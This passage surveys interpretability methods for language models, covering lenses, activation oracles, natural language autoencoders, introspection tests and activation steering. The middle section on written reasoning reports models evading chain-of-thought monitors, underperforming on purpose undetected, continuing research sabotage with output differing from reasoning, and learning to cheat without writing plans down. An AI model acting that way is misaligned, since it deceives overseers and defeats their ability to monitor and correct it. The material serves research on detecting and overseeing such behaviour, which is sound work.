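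Nanda also expects false positives, and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A commenter on his review tested the lens on a model that sometimes followed hints without mentioning them. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On prompts without hints, the lens stayed near chance, so the expected false positives did not appear there.

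### The R-lens and the J++ lens

The Jacobian lens produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether those layers contained nothing the model could put into words or the lens failed to read them.

*R-lens* suggests that the Jacobian lens was at fault. Errors build up as the software calculates gradients backwards through many layers, so the R-lens treats certain quantities as constants during that calculation, including the divisor in each normalisation step. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens first showed it at layer 14. The R-lens had no such advantage in the smallest models tested, but in larger ones its advantage grew with model size.

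As a rough check, the R-lens researchers trained linear probes to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and noted the earliest layer where the probes reached 99% accuracy. The R-lens came closer to that layer than the Jacobian lens did. For landmarks it succeeded at an earlier layer than the probes, so the probes' layer is not a strict limit.

The J++ lens followed in October. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the original method weights all token positions equally, even though some contribute very noisy gradients. J++ groups similar activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad groups. J++ also adopts the R-lens's backward pass and filters out meaningless tokens. It still produces one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original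 directly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier lens, but present the work as preliminary.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, whereas a lens produces words without grammar. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. They use LoRA, a low-compute method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

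The oracle's prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the software adds an activation *v* to the vector *x* at its placeholder:

new x = x + ‖x‖ × v/‖v‖

The bars mean length, so the added vector is always as long as the one already there. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

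Training requires questions with known answers. Some are about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone it set for the assistant. Others are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. For the rest, the answer is up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, so any text can supply these questions without human labelling. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. Training took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 for one with 70 billion.

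In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the text, and the oracle had never trained on activations from fine-tuned models. It matched or beat the best other method on three of four tests.

A correct answer may also show only that the oracle reconstructed the surrounding text from an activation and answered from that, as anyone who had read the text could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this text inversion. To discourage it, they had another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This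 and other changes raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

Oracles still often make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one why a model had responded as it did to a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle gave an unrelated story about memorable brand names. Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy on the secret-word test from 46.6% to 94.3% by sampling ten answers and accepting one only when at least eight matched. The oracle then gave an answer in only 19.4% of cases.

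The wording of the question matters too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw scores move by up to 10% after simple rephrasing. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeats the question with the options reversed and averages the results. Some oracles also answer "No" to almost everything. One such oracle had an accuracy of 50% on a test for flattery, no better than chance, because the cutoff between "Yes" and "No" was in the wrong place. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared how strongly the oracle leaned towards "Yes", a random flattering example scored higher than a random non-flattering one 83% of the time.

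The choice of training activations may also cause problems. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles trained the same way on activations from either the original model or versions taught to hide a secret word, and reports blind spots for particular concepts.

A probe is probably still the better tool for a narrow question with good labels. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on such tasks, but the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning, but add that reading the model's written reasoning often gives the same answer.

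### Natural language autoencoders

A researcher using an oracle must know what to ask, and the question may suggest the answer. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation without needing a question. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study.

The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation *h* takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes a description, *z*, of a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only that description. It keeps the layers up to the one that *h* came from, and a learned linear step turns its last activation into a reconstruction, R(z). Training tries to make the reconstruction match the original:

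loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

To judge the result, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that always gives the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from always giving the mean.

An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would need to keep in mind to predict the next words. The verbaliser learned to produce these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the description. After this stage, the reconstructions usually explained 0.3 to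 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Claude had seen only the text, so the verbaliser was learning to imitate guesses about the activations.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, *h*. The reconstructor turns each description back into a vector, and the closer that vector is to *h*, the higher the reward. The optimiser then makes the better descriptions in the group more likely. The reconstructor also takes an ordinary training step on the same batch to improve its reconstructions. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps keep the text readable. By the end of training, the variance explained had reached 0.6 to 0.8.

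The reward does not require the descriptions to be true, or even to be in English. In early runs without the supervised start, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. The finished versions seem to have avoided relying on a private code, since shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly. But descriptions do not necessarily become much more useful as reconstruction improves. During reinforcement learning, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% on a classification test.

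The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. This probably happens because training rewards descriptions that lead the reconstructor to the right vector, and the name of a related chronicle indicates Korean dynastic history almost as well as a true statement would. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims, removing true ones worsened the reconstruction most, followed by false claims on the right theme and then unrelated false claims. The pattern was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

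They therefore trust themes more than details, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. These habits are based on claims about the text, which anyone can check. There is no equivalent check for claims about what the model was thinking, and the verbaliser is capable enough to infer things that the activation does not contain.

NLAs also require a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million generated tokens. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, offer free access to NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on Neuronpedia. They also found that the verbaliser could sometimes label SAE features, though they did not know why.

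A related method, Gurnee and colleagues' "oracle lens", reconstructs less accurately in the hope of producing descriptions with fewer invented details. It trains the reconstructor first and then freezes it, so the reconstructor cannot adapt to false but convenient descriptions. The method explained 31% of the variance, though this was measured somewhat differently.

Researchers can also edit an NLA's description to produce a steering vector, and auditors have used these descriptions to look for the causes of strange behaviour. A lens or an NLA is a reasonable place to start if someone does not yet know what is wrong with a model. A probe can then test a specific suspicion with less computation.

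| Tool | Labels needed | Cost | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, for each property | Very low once the labels exist | One probability | Detects something that merely accompanies the property, or that the model does not use |
| Sparse autoencoder | None for training, but each feature needs a label afterwards | High, with a separate dictionary for each layer | A list of active features | Misses weak or rare concepts |
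| Logit lens | None | Almost none | Ranked tokens | Gives meaningless words in earlier layers |
| Jacobian lens | None | Low, with one fitting per model | Ranked tokens | Misses concepts that are not single tokens |
| Activation oracle | Questions with known answers, some of them generated from plain text | 10 to 90 processor-hours in the original tests | An answer to a question | Guesses confidently, or answers from the reconstructed text |
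| Natural language autoencoder | Machine-written descriptions for the supervised start only | Hundreds of processor-hours, then about 500 tokens per activation | A few short paragraphs | States false details on the right theme |

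## Asking a model about its own internal states

Reading a model's activations requires access to them, but anyone who can send text to a model can ask what it is doing and why. The answer comes in ordinary language and takes very little effort to get. However, the model produces it by predicting tokens, as it does all its text, and training rewards answers that sound right whether or not they describe what happened inside the model. Before relying on self-reports, a researcher therefore needs to know how often the model reports a state that is present and how often it reports one that is absent.

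### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text also becomes input for the tokens that follow. A single forward pass runs through the layers in order and allows only a limited number of steps, so on a hard problem the model has to write down intermediate results to build on them.

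Neel Nanda gives this explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of outside reviews that Anthropic published with its Jacobian lens paper. He doesn't expect this kind of monitoring to work forever, because larger models can do more within one forward pass.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for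 its new Astra model* quotes the model card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. Forkast, a news site, puts Astra's control over its reasoning at 60.9%, up from 16.1% for Sol, and reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that lets a model do more computation without writing anything down.

These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. It infers that evasion may be limited mostly to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Nanda's explanation. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if those flags depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that wrote less about its misbehaviour would receive fewer of them even if it misbehaved just as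 often.

A similar doubt applies to any measure based on what a model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks "verbalized metagaming", which is written reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to stress that the measure covers only metagaming that appears in the text. A lower count could mean that the model metagames less or that it writes less of its metagaming down.

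Anthropic found something comparable in Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* summarises a test in which the model had to continue work that already contained small actions compromising research. It continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, down from 12% for an earlier checkpoint. The rate was 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output was also much more likely to differ from its written reasoning.

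Developers can accidentally train a model to produce misleading reasoning. If the program that assigns rewards during reinforcement learning can see the reasoning, it may penalise a written plan to cheat, and the model may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such accidents could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. Later models could inherit the problem if their training starts from examples of this reasoning. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report does not rely much on monitoring the reasoning.

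### How an answer can be right without introspection

A model that says it is a transformer is right, but it learned this from training text and did not have to examine anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would produce a different report.
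- This dependence runs through the model's internals and not through text the model has already written.
- The model represents the state as a state of its own before reporting it, so the report is more than an urge to say a particular word.

Lindsey tests the last condition only indirectly. For the other conditions, researchers can check whether the model could have gotten a report right by guessing or by inference.

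| Where a correct answer might come from | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The model says it is a transformer | Change the internal state and see whether the answer changes |
| Its own earlier output | After several sentences about bridges, the model says it seems fixated on bridges | Count only reports made before the concept appears in the text |
| A push towards one word | The model begins "I am thinking about" and ends with the word researchers are amplifying | Ask whether anything unusual is present, so that the answer has to start with yes or no |
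| A tendency to say yes | The disturbance makes the model agree with everything | Ask unrelated questions to which the answer is no |
| Similarity to other models | The model predicts its own choices, but a closely related model could predict them too | Compare the two models' predictions |

### Concept injection

The control in the first row is the hardest to arrange, because researchers normally don't know what state a model is in. Lindsey's solution was to create the state himself:

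1. He asked the model to "Tell me about" a word, recorded the activations just before its answer, and subtracted the average for other words. This gave one direction for each of 50 randomly chosen words.
2. A new prompt told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. He added one of the directions to the residual stream at a single layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer.
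4. Another model graded the answer. It had to be coherent, say yes, identify the concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word.

Lindsey tested nine Claude models. Opus 4.1, one of the two best, succeeded in about 20% of trials when he injected at the most effective strength and the most effective layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. With no injection, the production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

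When the injection was weak, the model often simply denied detecting one. Very strong injections produced garbled text or answers dominated by the injected concept. In one case, the model denied detecting an injected thought but revealed the concept in its next sentence: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Under these conditions, a correct report is strong evidence, but a denial provides almost none. Suppose there are 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, and the model reports 20 of the injections and denies an injection in all the other trials. Then 80 of its 180 denials are wrong.

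Reports would also be less trustworthy if the state were rare. Even after 100 trials with no false alarms, the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. If one conversation in 100 contained the state, 10,000 conversations would produce 20 correct reports and could produce nearly 300 false ones.

Lindsey's controls rule out several simple explanations. The same injections did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. He also tried a prompt that invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it didn't have to claim a detection to talk about the injected concept. The detection rate was still 18%. Injected random directions had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 in 100.

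The results depended heavily on the prompt telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the injected concept. This matters because an auditor looking for an unknown problem can't describe it in advance.

Training after the initial next-token stage also mattered. Base models, which have had only that first stage, often gave false alarms and did no better than chance overall, as did some versions that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. A low score may therefore reflect how a model has learned to answer such questions as well as what it can detect.

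Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations are unusual for the context. Such a mechanism could produce a correct "yes" even if the model had no general ability to examine its internal states. It would also fit the results for random and reversed directions, which the model sometimes detected but described with words that followed no obvious pattern. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), grades detection separately from identification, and also scores identification when the model has to name a concept.

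In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called the word an accident. When he injected the "bread" direction into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting it after the reply did not have this effect, so the answer depended on activations from before the word appeared. Injection worked best at a layer only slightly past the middle of the model, which suggests a different mechanism from the one that detects injections.

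When a model correctly identifies an injected concept, any further details it gives deserve less trust. For example, Opus 4.1 described injected concepts as "overly intense", but Lindsey could verify only that it had detected an injection and named the right concept. Injection is also artificial and never occurs in training, so the 20% success rate may not apply to states that arise naturally.

### Reports, instructions and swaps in the J-space

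Anthropic's later experiments studied concepts that a model had activated by itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, which links directions in the residual stream to words the model is disposed to say. The paper's "J-space" is the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for.

The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer", and the model answered "Soccer". To find out whether the answer depended on this direction, they swapped it with the one for "Rugby":

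new h = h − (s − r) × soccer direction + (s − r) × rugby direction

Here *s* and *r* are the amounts of each direction in the activation *h*. If they were 5 and 1, they become 1 and 5, and everything else stays the same. The model then answered "Rugby".

Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. Gurnee and colleagues then derived directions for the same concepts without the lens and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part. When they also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, the effect of the outside part disappeared.

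They also adapted Lindsey's test by injecting lens directions while the model processed the question. The model named the injected concept in most trials, a much higher rate than Lindsey's 20%. But the answer already began with a claim to have detected a thought, so the test measured whether the model could name the concept, not whether it could detect the injection. A correct report of an injected elephant would also prove very little, because "elephant" was the most likely word even with no injection and was one of the most common false alarms in Lindsey's tests.

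Models could also change the contents of the J-space on request. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange", although the sentence didn't mention fruit. When it was asked to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Instructions to ignore a concept worked less well. The concept appeared less often than when the model was asked to focus on it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned at all.

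Changing the J-space affected the models' answers as well as the concepts they named. In a version of the earlier spider prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the "spider" direction probably did not just contain a trace of "eight".

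Using the same direction to replace "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But in a wider set that also included months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength raised this to 101. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present.

One experiment shows why a model's report may not reveal what controls its behaviour. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said French when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Similarly, a swap changed the model's answer about how many characters a line contained from 46 to 65, but did not change where it broke the line when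 writing.

So the model's report and its writing depended on different forms of information about the language. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a broader test of the same division. With the most active J-space contents removed throughout, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Asking a model about its reasoning is therefore more promising than asking about its grammar or habits.

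In the Qwen replication, Nanda and his colleagues got mixed results from these experiments. Swaps only weakly affected what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Their tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because they made errors or because the model was weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. In the external commentary, Nanda suspects that their questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

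### Outside commentary and the role of training

Anthropic's experiments are based on a theory that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. The theory holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many specialised processes at once. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), they accept many of the parallels with the brain but expect a model's self-reports to have limits, as people's do. Human introspection works mainly for slow, step-by-step thought. In experiments on "choice blindness", people who are given an option they did not choose often don't notice the switch and go on to explain why they chose it. Earlier Anthropic research similarly found that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

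Some of Dehaene and Naccache's suggestions led to new experiments. In one, a passage mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from early J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly answered France about five times as often. In another analysis, ambiguous evidence remained ambiguous in the first layers, but the J-space soon settled on one interpretation. If a model's reports depend on these later layers, it may describe one interpretation without indicating that it had represented another. Dehaene and Naccache also recommend testing whether the J-space contains the model's confidence and the limits of its knowledge.

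Some of the results may follow from how researchers chose the directions. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* objects that the method is built on reportability from the start. The objection is fair for the soccer experiment, and Gurnee and colleagues expected some relationship between the lens and what a model reports. It is less persuasive for the spider and Spanish experiments, because nothing in the definition of the lens requires these directions to affect unspoken reasoning but not ordinary writing. In the external commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues add that one would expect the lens to select influential directions, so their wide influence does not prove that they belong to one unified system.

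Training could explain the rest without any special faculty of self-examination. In Nanda's example, a model that reads the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether the text will need it. Many later computations can use that information, including the one that outputs the word. It is therefore efficient for training to produce a shared direction for basketball, which ends up aligned with the output "basketball". On this account, a model can report the concept because it might have needed to say it anyway. Training data also includes many examples of people describing their thoughts, which teach a model how such descriptions should sound.

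The swap results still hold under this explanation, since the answers changed when the researchers changed the internal state. But the explanation suggests that reports will be most accurate for things that training made useful to say. There is no similar reason to expect accurate reports about a state that affects behaviour but has never helped the model produce a word.

### Reporting behaviour learned in fine-tuning

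An auditor may care more about what fine-tuning has taught a model to do than about what the model is representing at one moment. Lindsey reviews several studies of whether models can report this. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Wang and colleagues found that models also did so when a steering vector produced the risky behaviour, which suggests that the description depended at least partly on the activations.

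Plunkett and colleagues tested this more precisely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for how much each attribute should count. The models could report these weights fairly accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate. Random weights are a good test because a model can't guess them from general knowledge, whereas it could produce a description like "risk-seeking" by chance.

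Researchers disagree about whether such reports show that a model has special access to itself. Binder and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and these models did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. But a model is more similar to itself than to any other model, and Song and colleagues found that models generally predict similar models better. They found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. Lindsey concludes that these studies show that models can predict themselves, but do not show that they do so by examining their internal states.

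A report that comes from self-prediction can still be useful to an auditor if it is accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers need models with known habits, including habits left out of any training on self-reports, and otherwise identical models without those habits. A model trained to confess might learn to name common kinds of misbehaviour whether or not it has them, and researchers could detect this only by testing the models without the habits.

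Such tests also need to include models that have learned to hide something. Lindsey's models had no incentive to give false reports, whereas OpenAI's tests of Astra showed how much a model can leave out when instructed to evade monitoring. Lindsey expects that if introspection improves, a main task of interpretability may be building "lie detectors" that check models' reports against their internal states.

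## Changing activations while the model runs

In the experiments on self-reports, researchers changed a model's activations to test what it could detect. Researchers also use this operation, called steering, to change what a model does. The hard part is finding a vector that changes the intended behaviour and a strength at which it has few other effects.

### Building and adding a steering vector

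The most common recipe goes by the name of Contrastive Activation Addition:

1. Write pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as the same answer in German and in English.
2. Run each text through the model and record the residual stream at one layer and one token, usually near the end of the answer.
3. Average the activations for each group and subtract: v = mean(German) − mean(English).
4. When the model answers a new prompt, add a multiple of this vector at the same layer: new h = h + αv.

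A positive α pushes the model towards German and a negative one pushes it away.

Suppose the residual stream had three numbers instead of thousands. Two German texts give (4, 0, 1) and (2, 0, 3), so their mean is (3, 0, 2). Two English texts give (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0), so their mean is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the English mean from the German mean gives v = (2, −1, 2). If a new prompt produces h = (4, 4, 7), steering with α = 1 changes it to (6, 3, 9), and α = 0.5 changes it to (5, 3.5, 8). Since v has length 3 and h has length 9, α = 1 adds a vector a third as long as the activation.

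Averaging cancels much of what is particular to one text, but it keeps anything that differs consistently between the groups. If the German answers are also shorter, the vector will probably push the model towards short answers as well.

The researcher also has to choose where to add the vector. If the aim is to match the effect of fine-tuning, *pre MLP steering* recommends adding the vector after the layer's MLP has written its output.

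### Removing, clamping and conditional steering

Several variants use the same direction in different ways. In the table, *u* is the German direction rescaled to length 1, which gives (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The amount of this direction in the activation above is h·u = 6.

| Variant | Calculation | Result for h = (4, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αv, with α = 1 | (6, 3, 9) |
| Removing | h − (h·u)u | (0, 6, 3) |
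| Clamping to 12 | h + (12 − h·u)u | (8, 2, 11) |
| Adding only below a threshold of 7 | h + αv if h·u < 7, otherwise h | (6, 3, 9), because 6 is below 7 |

Removing a direction sets the activation's component along it to zero, so there is no strength to choose. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats adding and removing a direction as complementary tests. If one direction controls a behaviour, adding it should produce the behaviour and removing it should suppress the behaviour.

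Clamping holds a quantity at a fixed value whatever the input. With a sparse autoencoder, that quantity is the strength of one feature, which the software sets by moving the activation along the feature's direction. Anthropic's researchers did this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. According to Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), such experiments were originally meant to check the features' labels. A feature that responds to the bridge and also makes the model talk about it is probably labeled correctly.

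Conditional steering aims to change a model's activations only when the model isn't already behaving as intended. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compare adding a vector at every token with adding it only at tokens whose activations fall below a threshold. They propose steering as a lightweight defence for deployed models, which need no correction at most tokens.

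The strength can also vary between activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes activation space as having basins, regions within which the model tends to undo small disturbances. For each activation, its method therefore picks a strength that should move it into the intended basin. In one test, the researchers moved only the first activation of a reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin. The model refused, and later activations stayed there without further steering.

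### Steering with a single neuron

An MLP neuron has a built-in steering vector, the fixed output vector that it adds to the residual stream. Raising the neuron's activation adds more of that vector, whatever the input.

There is some evidence that neurons can be used to steer a model, although they are usually weaker detectors than trained classifiers. Arora and colleagues used a circuit of about 100 neurons to control whether a model's verbs agreed with their subjects. They also studied questions that required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons corresponding to individual steps, and steering those groups changed the answer.

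Steering a model with just one neuron is more ambitious. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) wanted a chatbot character to be guarded in some replies and warm in others. They first tried four neurons from a public catalogue of steering recipes, and none worked. The "Partner" neuron, for example, made the model insert words such as "partner" without changing how it treated the other person.

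They then wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages, and ranked the neurons in Qwen3.5-4B by how differently they responded to the two. The model has 294,912 MLP neurons. To compare neurons fairly, Chawla and Dhiman calculated the change in activation from a dose *d*:

change in activation = d × (typical length of the residual stream) / (length of the neuron's output vector)

If the stream typically has length 40 and the neuron's output vector has length 0.5, a dose of 0.3 raises the neuron's activation by 24. This adds a vector of length 12, which is 30% of 40. The same dose adds a vector of the same length for any other neuron in the layer.

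At a dose of 0.3, one neuron in layer 9 raised the character's average distance from about 1.1 to between 2.6 and 3.0 on a five-point scale, depending on which of three AI raters did the scoring. Randomly chosen neurons from the same layer raised it to between 1.2 and 2.0. Some of the effect may therefore come from any disturbance to the model, but the chosen neuron clearly had a larger effect. A human reviewer who did not know which replies were which agreed about the direction of the effect, though many pairs seemed about the same.

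The neuron affected more than tone. When asked for 9 times 6, the character answered correctly in all three trials without steering, but in only one with steering. In some trials, the steered character replied, "Who cares about math".

### From an edited description to a steering vector

Writing contrasting texts takes some skill, and the texts may differ in unintended ways. Researchers can instead use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose reconstructor can turn any description into an activation. They edit a description, then use the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited versions to change the model's activations.

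Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a rhyming couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and normally ended the next line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then steered at the line break only:

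Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

new h = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here R is the reconstructor. Taking the difference cancels any error that appears in both reconstructions. Dividing by the length of Δ and multiplying by the length of *h* makes α the size of the change relative to the activation.

With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". One new line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that steering may fail because the plan matters most at another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is imperfectly reconstructed. They wanted to show that the description had some causal connection to the output, and a 50% success rate is enough to show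 that.

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, used the method to build a reusable control for models that check their own work too much. He trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and took 35 points in one solution where the model was about to express doubt. In each description, he replaced the last paragraph, which predicted the coming text, with one predicting that the solution would simply continue. He averaged the 35 differences into a single steering vector, which he added at paragraph breaks while the model worked on other problems.

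On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.82 percentage points. On the harder MATH-500, it wrote 31.3% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 3.05 points. On competition problems, with the activation change at full strength, the model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written texts would have worked as well without the NLA's descriptions, so the descriptions may not have been necessary.

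### Finding a usable strength

Every steering method needs an α large enough to produce the behaviour but small enough not to ruin the model's performance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses this trade-off theoretically. Chawla and Dhiman's character grew more distant up to a dose of about 0.4, but at 0.5 it became vaguer instead of more distant.

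Researchers usually find the usable range by trying many combinations of layer and strength. If they measure only the intended behaviour, they may choose a setting that breaks the model. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) found that high strengths (α) often produced nonsense, which an AI judge could mistake for success, for example by counting it as hallucination. The paper therefore scored text quality separately.

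Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, set out a stricter procedure and applied it to seven behaviours, including flattery, refusal and hallucination, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each behaviour, he chose the layer where steering had the largest combined effect in the two directions, then tried nine values of α from −2 to 2. He allowed a value only if accuracy on three general tests fell by no more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then kept the most effective allowed value and repeated the measurements on new questions.

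A setting passed this final check if the behaviour still changed in the intended direction and all three accuracy losses stayed within the budget. 37.5% of settings passed with the 1-point budget, 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5 points. The behavioural effects were quite stable, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the first set of questions and the new ones, so most failures probably came from the accuracy tests.

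The low pass rate at 1 point may partly reflect the size of those tests. Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the budget. If steering corrects 2% of 1,500 answers and makes another 2% wrong, accuracy doesn't change, but the interval still extends to about −1 point, so the setting is borderline. A 3-point budget leaves much more room for this noise.

Some of Raj's settings passed the three tests but still damaged abilities the tests didn't cover, and the effects did not always carry over from multiple-choice questions to free writing. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five steering methods on two models and found that side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour, so a steering strength that worked for one combination may need adjusting for another.

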